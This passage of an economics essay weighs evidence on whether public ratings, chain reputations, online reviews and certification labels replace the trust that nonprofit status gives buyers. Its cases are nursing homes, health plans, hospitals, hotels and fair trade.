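Despite the attention, publishing the scores had little general effect on which homes people chose or on the quality of care, according to *Does Information Matter?* (Grabowski and Town, 2011). The paper compared the pilot states with states where the scores came out later, using records from 1999 to 2005. Homes facing more competition did improve more than those facing less. The pilot states were only seven months ahead, so the comparison is best at detecting quick responses, and a market where people stay for years may respond slowly. But other evidence also suggests that few people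 used the early scores. In a 2004 survey that Perraillon and colleagues cite, only 28 per cent of hospital staff who arrange patients' discharge used the website, although they are better placed than most families to study such figures.

The star ratings had a clearer effect. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, studied 2.3 million admissions to about 16,000 nursing homes between 2005 and 2010. To separate the effect of the stars from what local people already knew, they worked out what each home's rating would have been before the stars existed. One-star homes lost 8 per cent of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4 per cent, while homes in between changed little.

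Since the stars appeared everywhere at once, that study had no group of homes without them. Perraillon and colleagues dealt with this by comparing homes just above and just below each cut-off. A home that narrowly makes the top 10 per cent on inspections is much like one that narrowly misses, but the first gets five stars and the second gets four. In the first half of 2009, a fourth or fifth star brought a home more admissions, but a second star did not. Low-rated homes have more residents on Medicaid, who are less likely to look up ratings online and may have no good home nearby.

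These results are limited evidence about the daughter, because about 92 per cent of the admissions that Werner and colleagues studied were for care after a hospital stay. Someone recovering from a hip replacement can usually complain for herself and expects to go home within weeks, so she depends less on trust than a man with dementia who will stay until he dies. The evidence that buyers use the stars therefore comes mostly from patients for whom contract failure is a smaller problem.

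Cheng measured the quality of California nursing homes by how many residents died within 90 days of admission, after allowing for how ill they were. Going to a home one standard deviation better cut a resident's chance of dying by about two percentage points, or 27 per cent. Yet people chose homes as if they would accept a 28.6 per cent higher chance of death to save a mile of travel, a trade that presumably no family would knowingly make. Residents who were older, less educated or had dementia responded less to quality than others did. People responded more to quality after star ratings were introduced, but Cheng still estimates that better information could prevent at least 250 to 850 deaths a year in the state's homes.

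### Full homes choose their residents

A family may find that a five-star nursing home has no free bed. When good homes are full, they do much of the choosing, and they have a financial reason to prefer residents who pay privately. In 2004, nursing homes charged private customers about 25 per cent more than Medicaid paid.

He and Konetzka (2015), in *Public Reporting and Demand Rationing*, compared admissions before and after the 2002 initiative at high-quality homes that were short of beds and low-quality homes that had room. After the scores were published, the high-quality homes took fewer Medicaid residents and more private-pay and Medicare residents, who bring in more money. The changes were small. *Moving Beyond Quality Strategic Responses of Nursing Home to Public Report Cards* found that low-scoring homes with empty beds gained Medicaid residents. A published score can therefore show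 a poor family which home is best while making it harder for them to get in.

Full nursing homes can also raise their prices. In *Quality Rating and Private-Prices*, Hirth and Huang (2015) collected the prices that about 4,400 homes in seven states charged private customers. Between 2008 and 2009, prices rose by 3.8 to 7.5 per cent more at five-star homes than at one-star homes. The difference was smaller, about 2 to 4 per cent, when they compared each home only with itself. The price difference appeared almost entirely in counties with many competing homes. The number of days that private customers spent in top-rated homes did not change significantly.

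This makes market share a poor measure of how much buyers trust the ratings, at least for the first few years. If more families want a place in a five-star nonprofit that is already full, its waiting list can grow and its price can rise while its share of residents stays the same.

### What improved and what got worse

For-profit homes have most reason to improve when unhappy families can go elsewhere. Zhao (2016), the published version of the paper, tests whether competition improved quality more once star ratings had made quality easier to see. A simple comparison would mislead, because a very good home attracts most of the residents in its county and so makes the county look uncompetitive. To avoid this, Zhao predicts each home's share of residents partly from how far people live from it. Competition generally had a rather limited effect on quality, but the effect became significantly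 stronger after the star ratings began.

Quality improved, but only slightly. The 2015 version covers 2,336 rural homes from 2006 to 2011. After the star ratings appeared, a one-standard-deviation increase in competition brought an extra fall of about 1 per cent in the share of residents with bedsores, and about the same for urinary infections. Roughly one resident in ten had each problem, so this means about one fewer case of each per thousand residents. Several other measures hardly changed. The gains were larger in homes with spare beds, as one would expect if homes improve to fill them.

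Homes can also raise their scores by shifting effort away from whatever the scores leave out, as schools are said to do when they teach to the test. Lu looked for this in 5,434 homes, 1,035 of them nonprofit, that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Scores came out partway through this period in the pilot states but not yet in the others, so she could compare changes in the two groups. She could also see how homes did on requirements that the initiative did not publish, because inspectors still checked them.

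Some of the published measures improved. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6 per cent, and fewer residents were confined to bed. Three other measures did not change significantly. Inspectors found 1.2 more violations per visit, mainly in the categories of quality of life and administration, which the initiative had largely ignored. Unpublished aspects of clinical care held steady, perhaps because a nurse who turns a resident to prevent bedsores also notices other problems.

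Nonprofits did all of this to the same extent as for-profits. This counts against the trust theory, which implies that nonprofits should have shifted less effort. Lu also checked whether nonprofits were copying for-profit rivals, but nonprofits with more for-profit homes nearby did not behave differently. She prefers an older theory by the economist Joseph Newhouse, in which a nonprofit tries to serve as many people as it can, as well as it can, while breaking even. Such a home would put more effort into whatever families had started to look at. The theory also predicts that nonprofits would gain residents, but their gain was too small to be statistically significant.

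Inspectors found 0.39 more violations after publication for each extra percentage point of a nonprofit home's revenue that came from donations. Lu suggests that homes may have used their scores to impress small donors, who find it hard to judge a home otherwise. Only 542 of the 1,035 nonprofits had reported their donations, so this explanation is tentative. If Lu is right, published scores can mislead the small donors who, on Hansmann's account, most need the nonprofit form.

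Zhao found a milder version of teaching to the test after 2009. The new ratings either made no difference to the effect of competition on nine clinical measures that CMS left out of the stars, or made it worse. He thinks the tradeoff may be worthwhile, because CMS chose important measures for the stars and kept publishing the others. Bedsores are indeed expensive and painful, but one of his arguments, that flu vaccination is not cost-effective for healthy people between 65 and 74, applies poorly to nursing home residents, who are mostly older than that and seldom healthy.

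### Why a partial rating can leave a reason to prefer nonprofits

Lu's result is consistent with nonprofits giving better care than for-profits. Nonprofits had fewer violations to begin with, and they stay ahead if both kinds of home neglect the same things to the same extent. A hypothetical example shows how the gap can persist, or grow, while the ratings improve.

Suppose a for-profit nursing home has 80 hours of nursing time a day and a nonprofit of the same size has 100. Each splits its time evenly between care that will count towards a new rating, such as preventing bedsores, and care that will not, such as answering call bells promptly.

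| Hours a day | For-profit, rated care | For-profit, unrated care | Nonprofit, rated care | Nonprofit, unrated care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rating | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Both homes move 10 hours | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| For-profit moves 20, nonprofit moves 10 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| For-profit hires for 20 extra hours, nonprofit moves 10 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The second row is closest to what Lu found. Both homes get a better rating and answer bells more slowly, and the nonprofit still provides 10 more hours of each kind of care. In the third row, the homes' ratings are equal, but the gap in unrated care has doubled to 20 hours. A daughter who cares most about whether someone comes when her father rings now has more reason to choose the nonprofit than she had before, even though both homes have the same number of stars. The rating works as its designers hoped only in the last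 row, where the for-profit improved its score by hiring nurses instead of reassigning them.

Lu's evidence suggests that homes shifted effort to the measured areas of care rather than spending more. Violations rose in other areas after publication, and among nonprofits neither total costs nor labour costs per unit of care changed significantly. Counting total nursing hours in a rating would make it harder to improve a score this way. The star ratings do include staffing, but for years homes could exaggerate it.

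In the worked example based on Glaeser and Shleifer's model, buyers who switched to a for-profit got better service if the audit covered more than a quarter of quality. If the audit led the for-profit to divert effort from unverifiable quality, cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1, the audit would have to cover more than a third for them to get better service.

### What the nonprofit label still tells a buyer

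Nonprofits did well in the first star ratings. In the data of Perraillon and colleagues, they made up 16 per cent of one-star homes and 42 per cent of five-star homes. Based on their figures, about half of nonprofit homes had four or five stars, compared with 28 per cent of for-profits. But there were so many more for-profits that they still made up about 55 per cent of homes with four or five stars. A family that relied on nonprofit status alone would have missed most of these homes and might have picked one of the several hundred nonprofits with one star.

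If families follow the star ratings, more of them could choose nonprofits at first. The shifts that Werner and colleagues found would raise the nonprofit share of admissions by about a third of a percentage point. This rough estimate assumes that, within each star level, nonprofits and for-profits gain or lose admissions in proportion to their numbers. Ratings should reduce the nonprofit share only later, if for-profits catch up in the ratings or if families who used to choose by the nonprofit label decide that a four-star for-profit is good enough.

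No published study seems to track either the nonprofit share of residents or the extra price of a nonprofit from before the star ratings to after. The closest evidence on market share is a test Lu reports in a footnote. She reasoned that if families had been using nonprofit status as a sign of quality, for-profits should have gained share once the 2002 scores gave them another way to show their quality. She found no such gain, but she gives no figures, and families had had little time to react.

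Hirth and Huang compare prices only for 2009, when for-profit homes charged about 4 per cent less than nonprofits with the same number of stars, after adjusting for size, location and the kinds of residents they had. At the median price, that is about $7 a day, or $2,500 a year. The price gap between five-star and one-star homes was only slightly larger, at 5 per cent. Private customers may have been paying nonprofits more for reassurance that the stars did not give them. They may also have been paying for nicer rooms or more expensive care that the stars did not measure. Without the same comparison for earlier years, nobody can say whether the star ratings had reduced the price difference between nonprofits and for-profits.

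Zhao, by contrast, estimated that nonprofit status made a home less attractive to residents in the rural counties he studied, all else being equal. This may not conflict with Hirth and Huang's result, because he counted Medicare patients, who do not choose a home based on price, while they looked at people spending their own money. Nonprofits might also work less hard than for-profits to fill empty beds. Still, his result is a reason not to assume that nonprofits in every market had a trust advantage for ratings to remove.

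Ratings can make the nonprofit label more reliable even as the nonprofit share shrinks. If the worst nonprofits are the first to give up their status, as Jones and colleagues found, the average quality of the rest goes up.

Some researchers want CMS to tell families more about who owns a nursing home. Penn LDI's *Nursing Home Closures Held Steady Despite the Pandemic But Rural Access Worsened* reports a proposal to add a flag beside the stars when a home has recently changed owners. The inspection stars are based on a home's last three inspections, which are about a year apart, so for some time after a sale they mostly reflect care under the previous owner.

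## Reputation and expert buyers: health plans compared with hospitals

A family that finds star ratings hard to interpret may choose a nursing home whose name they recognise, or ask a doctor where to go. Well-known chains and expert advisers can both help a for-profit company sell something that customers cannot judge alone. American health care had both in the 1980s, when for-profit companies began to take over the market for prepaid health plans. Yet for-profit companies did not reduce the nonprofit share of hospital beds, even though Hansmann thought hospital patients needed nonprofits less than health-plan members did. Something other than trust must have kept the hospitals nonprofit, or helped for-profit companies enter the health-plan market, or both.

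### A name with many branches

A driver who stops overnight at an independent motel in a strange town will probably never return. Suppose the owner saves $10 by not cleaning her room properly, and would make a $40 profit if she came back. If only one such guest in twenty would have come back, a dirty room costs him an average of $2 in future profit, so he gains by skimping. A chain with motels in many towns has more to lose, because the same driver may stop at another of them next month. If she would have spent five more nights with the chain, the dirty room costs it $200. *The economic advantages of chain organization*, by the economist Brett Hollenbeck, suggests that chains create repeat business between sellers and customers who would otherwise deal only once.

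A chain offers what Hansmann calls a "reputational hostage", because customers can punish every branch for what one branch does. Chains had become common among for-profit providers of human services by the 1990s. In 1992 KinderCare, the largest American child-care company, ran more than 1,200 centres with room for 145,000 children. Seven of the eight child-care companies with more than 5,000 places were for-profit. Access to shareholders' capital would also explain why most of the largest companies were for-profit.

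But most of the $200 loss falls on the chain's other motels. A local owner who only rents the name still saves $10 and loses $2, so the chain has to watch him. Hollenbeck (2018), in *Online Reputation Mechanisms and the Decreasing Value of Chain Affiliation*, describes how hotel chains give local owners a manual of standard procedures, keep the right to inspect, and may charge a fee if a hotel falls short. Customers who trust the name are therefore relying partly on inspection by the chain, whose own revenue is at stake.

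Reputation works only for things that somebody eventually finds out. A traveller can see that a motel room is dirty, but a daughter may never learn that staff sedated her father to keep him quiet. In a four-state study of child care, for-profit chains were among the centres that did worse on the aspects of care parents could not easily observe.

### Experts who choose for others

An employer choosing a health plan for 10,000 workers can spend $100,000 on comparing plans, which is only $10 a worker. Nobody buying for herself would spend that much. The employer also has more power over the plan afterwards. If the employer leaves, the plan loses 10,000 members at once, so it has a reason to keep promises it might break to a single member. Hansmann argues that large employers and unions know enough about buying medical care to see little extra protection in a nonprofit.

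Hospital patients have doctors to choose for them. In the hospitals Hansmann describes, most doctors were independent contractors, and he saw them as their patients' purchasing agents. The hospital itself mainly supplied a bed, meals, nursing and medical supplies, which a doctor who visited every day could judge fairly well.

An expert protects the patient only as far as their interests match. An employer might be content with a plan that is cheap and covers ordinary ailments promptly but skimps on care for the one worker in a thousand who needs a very expensive treatment. Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan (2002), in *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry*, point out that doctors also have their own interests, and may press a hospital to keep facilities it no longer needs because their incomes depend on those facilities.

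### What happened to the two industries

A health maintenance organisation (HMO) collects a fixed payment for each member and provides or arranges whatever care the member needs. If it refuses a scan that costs $1,000, it keeps that money, and the member may never learn that the scan would have found a tumour. A hospital that charges for each service gains nothing by refusing, although Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed sum for most admissions since 1983, which gives them some of the same incentive. HMOs also supply the doctors' services, so members have less independent advice. Hansmann therefore considered the trust argument for nonprofits more persuasive for HMOs than for hospitals.

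The figures moved in the opposite direction. Those up to 1993 come from Hansmann, and the later ones come from KFF's *MarketFacts* (1999), a fact sheet on managed care finances.

| | Starting share | Early 1990s | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit share of HMO members | 12% (1981) | 52% (1993) | 63% (January 1998) |
| For-profit share of hospital beds | 6% (1971) | 12% (1992) | 13% (1996) |
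| Nonprofit share of hospital beds | 63% (1971) | 64% (1992) | – |
| Government share of hospital beds | 31% (1971) | 24% (1992) | – |

Hansmann dates the 63 per cent figure to 1965, but he says in a footnote that counts including federal hospitals apparently do not exist before 1971, and he uses 1971 in his later paper with Kessler and McClellan. The 1996 hospital figure covers only community hospitals, which exclude federal ones. For-profits had 9 per cent of community hospital beds in 1980, so their share grew only modestly over the next sixteen years.

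For-profit hospital companies doubled their share between 1971 and 1992, while the government share fell by seven percentage points. For-profits gained six of those points and nonprofits gained the other one, and nonprofits still run most American hospitals.

No single data series extends the HMO figures to the present. The nearest recent evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's own Medicare coverage. According to MedPAC's *A Data Book* (2026), these plans had 35.5 million members in February 2026, well over half of them in HMOs. The consultancy Chartis estimates in *Medicare Advantage market growth slows amid intensified headwinds* (2025) that for-profit insurers hold nearly three-quarters of this market.

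### Why for-profits took over health plans

Nonprofit HMOs owed their early dominance largely to the law. Until the early 1970s, state laws backed by the medical profession effectively banned investors from owning medical practices, and allowed prepaid group practice only if a nonprofit ran it. The federal Health Maintenance Organization Act of 1973 overrode these laws, but its incentives for new HMOs favoured nonprofits until Congress later made them neutral. The 88 per cent share that nonprofits held in 1981 is therefore little evidence of whom members trusted. The law similarly affected life insurance, where new companies often became mutuals if their state let a mutual start with less capital.

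The Program of All-Inclusive Care for the Elderly (PACE), a smaller programme, has since gone through a similar change. It gives frail older people medical and social care so that they can stay out of nursing homes. Federal rules largely reserved it for nonprofit and public bodies until 2015. By 2021, according to *For-Profit Program for All Inclusive Care for the Elderly Plans*, for-profits served 21 per cent of its 63,741 members, whose average age was 77. For-profits gained this share even though many members must be nearly as dependent on trust as the father with dementia.

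Rapid growth may explain even more of the change in HMOs than the law does. In 1981, nonprofits had 88 per cent of HMO members. If their membership had stayed constant and every newcomer had joined a for-profit, the for-profit share would have reached 52 per cent once total membership had grown by 83 per cent. But total membership roughly quadrupled between 1981 and 1993. On those figures, nonprofit plans more than doubled in size while losing 40 points of market share, so members were not abandoning them.

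For-profits could keep up with this demand because they could sell shares. KFF reports that the stock-market value of HMO companies rose from $3.3 billion at the start of 1987 to $38.9 billion in late 1997. Some nonprofit plans converted to for-profit status, usually leaving their assets to a charitable foundation. By February 1999, health-care conversions had created at least 109 foundations. Only 11 came from health plans, but those 11 held almost half of the foundations' $13 billion in total assets. When a plan converts, its members move from a nonprofit to a for-profit without choosing to, although most can leave later if they object.

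The need for capital alone cannot explain why HMOs and hospitals diverged. Hospitals need far more buildings and equipment than HMOs do, so the lack of shareholders should have hurt nonprofit hospitals more than nonprofit HMOs. But lacking shareholders matters most when an industry is growing, and the hospital industry was not.

For-profit health insurers had already found another way to gain customers, without being trusted more than Blue Cross. Nonprofit hospitals set up Blue Cross in the late 1920s to help patients pay their bills, and it traditionally charged everyone in an area similar premiums. A for-profit insurer could therefore offer a lower price to employers with young, healthy workers, leaving Blue Cross with customers who cost more to cover.

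Hansmann attributes much of the for-profits' success among HMOs to expert buyers and chains. By the early 1990s the six largest for-profit chains had about a quarter of all HMOs, and much of the membership came through employers. His explanation is plausible, but Medicare Advantage gives reason to doubt it. Its members mostly choose for themselves, from an average of 39 plans offered by eight insurers, and for-profits have an even larger share there than they had among all HMOs in 1998. Chains explain this market better than expert buyers do. MedPAC (2026) calculated that three companies, UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, had 54 per cent of members outside employer and special-needs plans in July 2025.

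The HMO figures do favour the trust theory in one respect. For-profits grew mostly through looser plans that contracted with independent doctors and acted mainly as insurers. Such plans have less control over treatment, and so less opportunity to skimp on it. Members had most to fear from a profit motive in HMOs that employed their own doctors or worked through a single medical group, and 80 per cent of those were still nonprofit in 1993. But many of them dated from the years when the law allowed only nonprofits, and about a third of all HMOs fell into categories too vague to classify. Plans of this type, whoever owned them, also shrank from 81 per cent of HMO members in 1980 to 12 per cent in 1998.

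### Accreditation and scores came late

For-profit health plans achieved a large part of their growth before accreditation or national quality comparisons began, so neither can explain why people first accepted them. For-profits had 26 per cent of HMO membership by 1985 and 52 per cent by 1993. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, the main accreditor of health plans, began accrediting plans in 1991, and national comparisons of their scores followed in the middle of the decade. Medicare did not publish star ratings for its private plans until 2007, according to *Impact of Medicare Advantage Prescription Drug Plan Star Ratings on Enrollment*.

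Accreditation and scores may have helped for-profit plans keep growing after 1993. They may also have been a response to the growth of for-profit plans. The standard set of plan scores was called the Health Plan Employer Data and Information Set and, as the name suggests, was intended for employers. On the second account, expert buyers came first and then asked for better information.

Medicare's ratings have not shown that for-profit plans match nonprofits on quality. Healthcare Finance News' *See the Medicare Advantage 2024 star ratings list* reports that 56 per cent of nonprofit contracts that included drug coverage earned four or more stars in the 2024 ratings, compared with 36 per cent of for-profit ones. These figures count contracts, not members. A contract can cover plans in many places, and one contract accounts for more than 45 per cent of Humana's members. A buyer in one county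 can therefore use a rating, much like a chain's name, to learn about the service people received elsewhere.

Yet in the same year 82 per cent of the 1.7 million additional members went to for-profits, according to Axios' *CVS-Aetna leads for-profit insurers' Medicare Advantage enrollment surge* (2024). Medicare pays extra to plans with four or more stars, which should help nonprofits. But members can easily compare premiums and extra benefits such as dental cover, and Chartis found that plans that improved their benefits grew faster than those that cut them. For-profits seem to have done well on these visible features without closing the measured gap in quality.

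Hansmann raised the possibility that nonprofits would recover once HMO growth slowed and they had time to catch up, though he doubted it. In 2025 Medicare Advantage grew by only 3.9 per cent. For-profits' share of that growth fell to about 55 per cent, which is below their share of existing members, so their total share must have slipped a little. But some large for-profits had chosen to shrink that year because costs were rising, and when Aetna and Humana cut back, Blue Cross plans and other nonprofits tended to pick up the members. When Premera, a nonprofit Blue Cross plan, stopped selling Medicare Advantage plans, 31,000 of its members in Washington state had to find new coverage, and UnitedHealth gained 70,000 members there. One unusual year is too little evidence to show that Hansmann was wrong to doubt a recovery.

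### Hospitals with no owner to close them

Hansmann called the nonprofit form "largely anachronistic" in the hospital industry. Patients had stopped relying on charity, and doctors could judge hospitals for them. He found no clear evidence that nonprofit hospitals gave better care and no convincing evidence that they gave more free care. He thought nonprofits would have a much smaller part in the industry if it were rebuilt from nothing. But in Hirth's model, nonprofits may keep their for-profit rivals honest, so similar quality in the two wouldn't show that nonprofits are unnecessary.

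He argued that they survived because capital tends to stay inside a nonprofit. In his example of two hospitals with $100 million in assets each, the less efficient nonprofit can still grow by up to 3 per cent a year, because no owner demands its earnings.

The same arithmetic applies when demand falls. Suppose each hospital's earnings before tax drop by $5 million, to $10 million at the for-profit and $1 million at the nonprofit. After tax at 50 per cent, the for-profit makes $5 million, a return of 5 per cent. Its owners could get 7.5 per cent elsewhere, so they have reason to close wards or sell the building. The nonprofit makes $500,000 and can still expand slightly. If it made nothing, it could stay the same size indefinitely, and if it lost money, it could live on its reserves for years. Its managers may do this in good faith, believing they have a duty to spend everything they have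 on hospital care.

Between 1980 and 1999, the number of days patients spent in non-federal short-stay hospitals fell by 45 per cent, but the number of beds fell by only 25 per cent. Hansmann and colleagues asked whether ownership explained this slow response to falling demand. They compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan areas from 1985 to 1994, using changes in the number of older residents as a stand-in for changes in demand. Where that number fell, for-profit hospitals cut capacity most readily, followed by public hospitals and then religious nonprofits, with secular nonprofits clearly the slowest.

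Religious and secular nonprofits are both subject to the nondistribution constraint, so the legal rule alone cannot explain the difference between them. Religious hospitals often answer to a church and public hospitals answer to a government, both of which have other uses for the money. Secular nonprofits usually answer to a board that chooses its own members. The study left out rural hospitals and did not estimate how much of the national nonprofit share was due to slow exit, but it supports the idea that capital stays in a hospital when there is no owner to move it elsewhere.

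Earlier work by Kessler and McClellan found that elderly heart-attack patients cost more to treat and died more often in areas with more hospital capacity per patient. To release the capital tied up in spare beds, Hansmann proposed requiring a nonprofit hospital's directors to justify turning down any serious offer for its assets, and allowing the bidder to sue them. The proceeds of a sale would go to charitable purposes such as research.

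Nonprofit HMOs had much less capital to trap than hospitals did. A health plan consists largely of contracts with doctors and members, and members can often switch plans once a year, whereas a hospital building may last for fifty years. Hansmann and colleagues list HMOs among the industries where nonprofits remain after buyers stop needing them, but the enrolment figures suggest that nonprofit HMOs did not remain for long.

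### When online reviews replace a chain's name

In health care, subsidies, legal preferences and trapped capital make it hard to tell whether one source of trust has replaced another. The question is easier to study in restaurants and hotels. Few are nonprofits, but customers have long used chain names to avoid a bad meal or a dirty room, and review websites have given them another way to do it.

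Luca (2011), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, combined ratings from the review site Yelp with restaurant revenue data that the state of Washington collects for tax. The data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). Better restaurants get both better reviews and more customers, so a simple comparison would not show what the reviews add. Luca therefore used Yelp's rounding of displayed ratings. Two restaurants with almost the same average score can appear half a star apart if they fall on either side of a cut-off, so any jump in revenue at that point must come from the stars.

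An extra Yelp star raised revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. The effect came entirely from independent restaurants, presumably because diners already knew what to expect from chains. Chains also lost market share as Yelp spread. This result is the closest of the three to what the trust theory predicts for nonprofits, but it is also the least certain, because the rounding method does not apply to it.

Hollenbeck estimated how much a chain name adds to a hotel's revenue. His data cover 5,265 hotels in Texas from 2000 to 2015, with monthly revenues from tax records and 1.44 million online reviews. Because chain hotels might have better locations, he compared revenue before and after the change at the 663 hotels that joined or left a chain during those years. On average, a chain name raised a hotel's revenue by about 25 per cent, or $170,000 a year for a hotel with 80 rooms.

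| Extra revenue from belonging to a chain | 2000 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All hotels | 31.8% | 19.3% |
| Small or rural markets | 25% | 6.9% |
| Medium-sized and suburban markets | 33.4% | 13.7% |
| Large cities | 34.5% | 25.9% |

The overall premium fell by about two-fifths (more than half, according to the paper's abstract). It fell by roughly 12 percentage points among one- and two-star hotels, and much less among better ones. We would expect this pattern if reviews were replacing the chain name as a guide to quality, because a bad night is a bigger risk at a cheap motel in an unfamiliar town. Business travellers at better hotels may care more about loyalty points, which reviews can't replace.

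Other changes could have lowered the premium over fifteen years. For example, review websites also made independent hotels easier to find and book. Hollenbeck has some evidence that the reviews themselves mattered. More reviews, and longer ones, raised the revenue of independent hotels but not of chain hotels. The result held when he used only the changes in reviews that followed TripAdvisor's decisions to set a minimum length of 100 characters in 2009 and raise it to 200 in 2012. Those decisions made reviews more informative without changing the hotels. Within chains, the link between a hotel's revenue and its own rating grew about fourfold, while the link between its revenue and the chain's average rating weakened by about a third.

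By 2015, a hotel chain's name was hardly worth paying for in small towns. A hotel there with $1 million in revenue as an independent could bring in $1.069 million under a chain's name, but chains typically charge royalties of 7 to 10 per cent of revenue, so it would owe between $75,000 and $107,000. Unless the chain also lowered the hotel's costs, the owner would earn more by staying independent. Similarly, a founder has little financial reason to give up profits for nonprofit status once buyers will pay little extra for it.

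A chain's name is only a partial substitute for nonprofit status, though. The name reassures customers because the company would damage its reputation if they caught it cheating, whereas nonprofit status reassures them because managers have less to gain from cheating. Reviews can replace the name so directly because they also depend on customers finding out what the company did. A hotel guest knows by morning whether the room was clean, but someone whose health plan refused a scan may never know whether she needed it. Reviews therefore cannot replace whatever reassurance a nonprofit plan gives her about the refusal.

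Hotels can also respond to a change in trust much faster than hospitals. A hotel owner whose franchise agreement ends can take down the sign and keep the building, but the managers of a nonprofit hospital cannot turn it into their own business. Even if better information made patients stop caring about nonprofit status as quickly as travellers in small towns lost interest in chains, the change might not appear in the hospital figures for decades.

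## Private certification and who checks the certifier

Someone buying a diamond usually cannot tell a good stone from a poor one, and may never find out which she bought. The economist Sherwin Rosen asked why, if the trust theory is right, diamond sellers are not nonprofits. Glaeser and Shleifer, who report the question, reply that buyers can rely on the Gemological Institute of America, itself a nonprofit, to grade the stone. They presume that it is a nonprofit partly to assure buyers that sellers cannot easily corrupt it. If so, certification lets jewellers operate for profit but still depends on a nonprofit for buyers' trust.

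### How a certificate works

Certification begins with a standard, such as a scale for the colour and clarity of diamonds. An assessor compares what the seller offers with the standard. If it passes, the certifier grants a mark, and buyers rely on the mark instead of the seller's character. Private certifiers usually wait for sellers to apply, and Asseyer and Weksler describe certificates as information that sellers obtain and disclose voluntarily. The government, by contrast, rates nearly every American nursing home whether or not the home wants a rating.

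Private certification works well for diamonds. Suppose a jeweller could gain $2,000 by selling a $3,000 stone as one worth $5,000. This is as much as the care home in the earlier example could gain from a resident in a month. A $100 grading report removes the temptation. The stone doesn't change, so the grader needs to examine it only once, whereas a care home can treat residents well on the day of the assessment and badly the day after.

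### Fair trade before and after the label

Fair trade is a harder test, because the buyer pays for something that happens far away. An importer promises small producers in poor countries a better price and better terms, and charges shoppers more. A fair trade banana is physically no different from an ordinary one. The shopper gets the fruit, but is otherwise in much the same position as the donor to Oxfam.

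Nonprofits and cooperatives built the fair trade market, as Becchetti and Huybrechts (2008) explain in *The dynamics of Fair Trade as a mixed-form market*. Before shoppers had a label they recognised, they could rely on the nondistribution constraint to keep the extra money from going to shareholders. Managers could still have spent it on their own salaries, so many organisations also gave donors and volunteers a say in decisions. Volunteers, who work unpaid, are unlikely to put up with a manager who cheats. For-profit companies stayed out until the mid-1990s, partly because shoppers would have had little reason to trust them.

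Labelling schemes, which date from the late 1980s, separated selling coffee from vouching for it. Becchetti and Huybrechts describe the label as bundling the trust signals of the early fair trade organisations "in a package that can be bought by any company". Doherty and Davies (2012) report in *Where now for fair trade* that Wal-Mart, Nestlé and Tesco obtained licences in 2005 to put the Fairtrade mark on some of their own products. UK sales under the mark grew from less than £100 million in 2003 to £1.32 billion in 2011.

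Most sales had already moved to labelled goods by then. Weltagrarbericht's *North America and Europe (NAE) Report* counts 2,845 world shops (specialist fair trade shops) in Europe in 2003–04, compared with 56,700 supermarkets that stocked fair trade goods. Labelled products brought in €597 million of an estimated €660 million in retail sales. World shops sold about €120 million of goods, some of which must have been labelled, since their sales and the labelled sales add up to more than the total.

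Forum Fairer Handel's *Auf einen Blick* reports fair trade sales of €2.7 billion in Germany in 2025, of which Fairtrade-labelled products made up 84 per cent. Companies recognised as dedicated to fair trade sold €275 million, or about 10 per cent, and world shops and similar local groups sold €87 million, or about 3 per cent. These categories describe a seller's commitment to fair trade and are only a rough guide to its legal form. Some of the nonprofit pioneers, for example, set up their own commercial companies.

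The figures fit the forecast that for-profits will take over once something else protects buyers, and so does the timing, since for-profits arrived after the label. But supermarkets had twenty times as many outlets and could sell for less, so they would probably have won most of the market from any seller whose goods they could credibly stock. According to Becchetti and Huybrechts, for-profits also entered because the pioneers had shown that people would pay for fair trade, and because large companies wanted an inexpensive way to look responsible.

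The specialist shops may have kept their customers while supermarkets found new ones, much as nonprofit health plans grew while losing market share. Fairtrade products rose from 0.10 per cent of German food spending in 2008 to 0.99 per cent in 2025, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Umsatz und Marktanteil von Fairtrade-Lebensmitteln* (2026). A survey of Italian consumers that Becchetti and Huybrechts cite found that people who bought fair trade products in supermarkets were also more likely to buy them in world shops. In Germany, sales by world shops and local groups grew by 10 per cent in 2025, about twice as fast as the whole fair trade market.

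Still, most shoppers now seem to trust the certification mark rather than the shop. In Austria, 98 per cent of people know the Fairtrade mark and 87 per cent trust it, according to a 2025 survey in Fairtrade Österreich's *Fakten und Zahlen* (2026).

### What the label left out

The international Fairtrade labelling organisation, FLO, certified products rather than companies, so a company could carry the mark on one brand of chocolate and buy the rest of its cocoa as before. Doherty and Davies compared the fair trade movement's founding principles with what the labellers enforced.

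| Principle | What happened in practice by 2011 |
|---|---|
| A minimum price | FLO enforced it, but one researcher found that the minimum for coffee had fallen far behind the cost of living since 1988 |
| A premium for community projects | Buyers paid it, but interviews with Kenyan tea producers suggested that it did not always reach their communities |
| Long-term contracts | Contracts often lasted one season, and large retailers ignored the principle |
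| Traceable purchases and payment in advance | FLO suspended both requirements for a number of commodities in 2008 |
| Democratic organisation of producers | Cooperatives kept it, but FLO did not insist on union representation at certified plantations |

Doherty and Davies had worked in the fair trade business for a long time, so they may have been inclined to see the pioneers' methods as the proper ones. But they do not blame every failure on large companies. The minimum price for coffee had been a problem since labelling began, and the supply chains in which researchers found that the premium was not reaching the people it was meant for mostly belonged to specialist fair trade organisations. For much of the period, even the outdated minimum was well above what coffee growers could get elsewhere.

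The omissions gave large companies a cost advantage over the pioneers that had made the mark worth having. The pioneers went on tracing their purchases, whatever it cost, because they considered it part of their purpose. A large company could skip the tracing and carry the same mark. Before the label existed, a shopper could have guessed at the difference from the seller's name, but with the label both packets looked equally fair.

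Some pioneers responded with a second mark, for organisations that deal only in fair trade. It covers all of an organisation's work, including technical help for producers and campaigns to change trade rules. In effect, this mark certifies the seller's character, which buyers were not supposed to need to judge once products carried a label.

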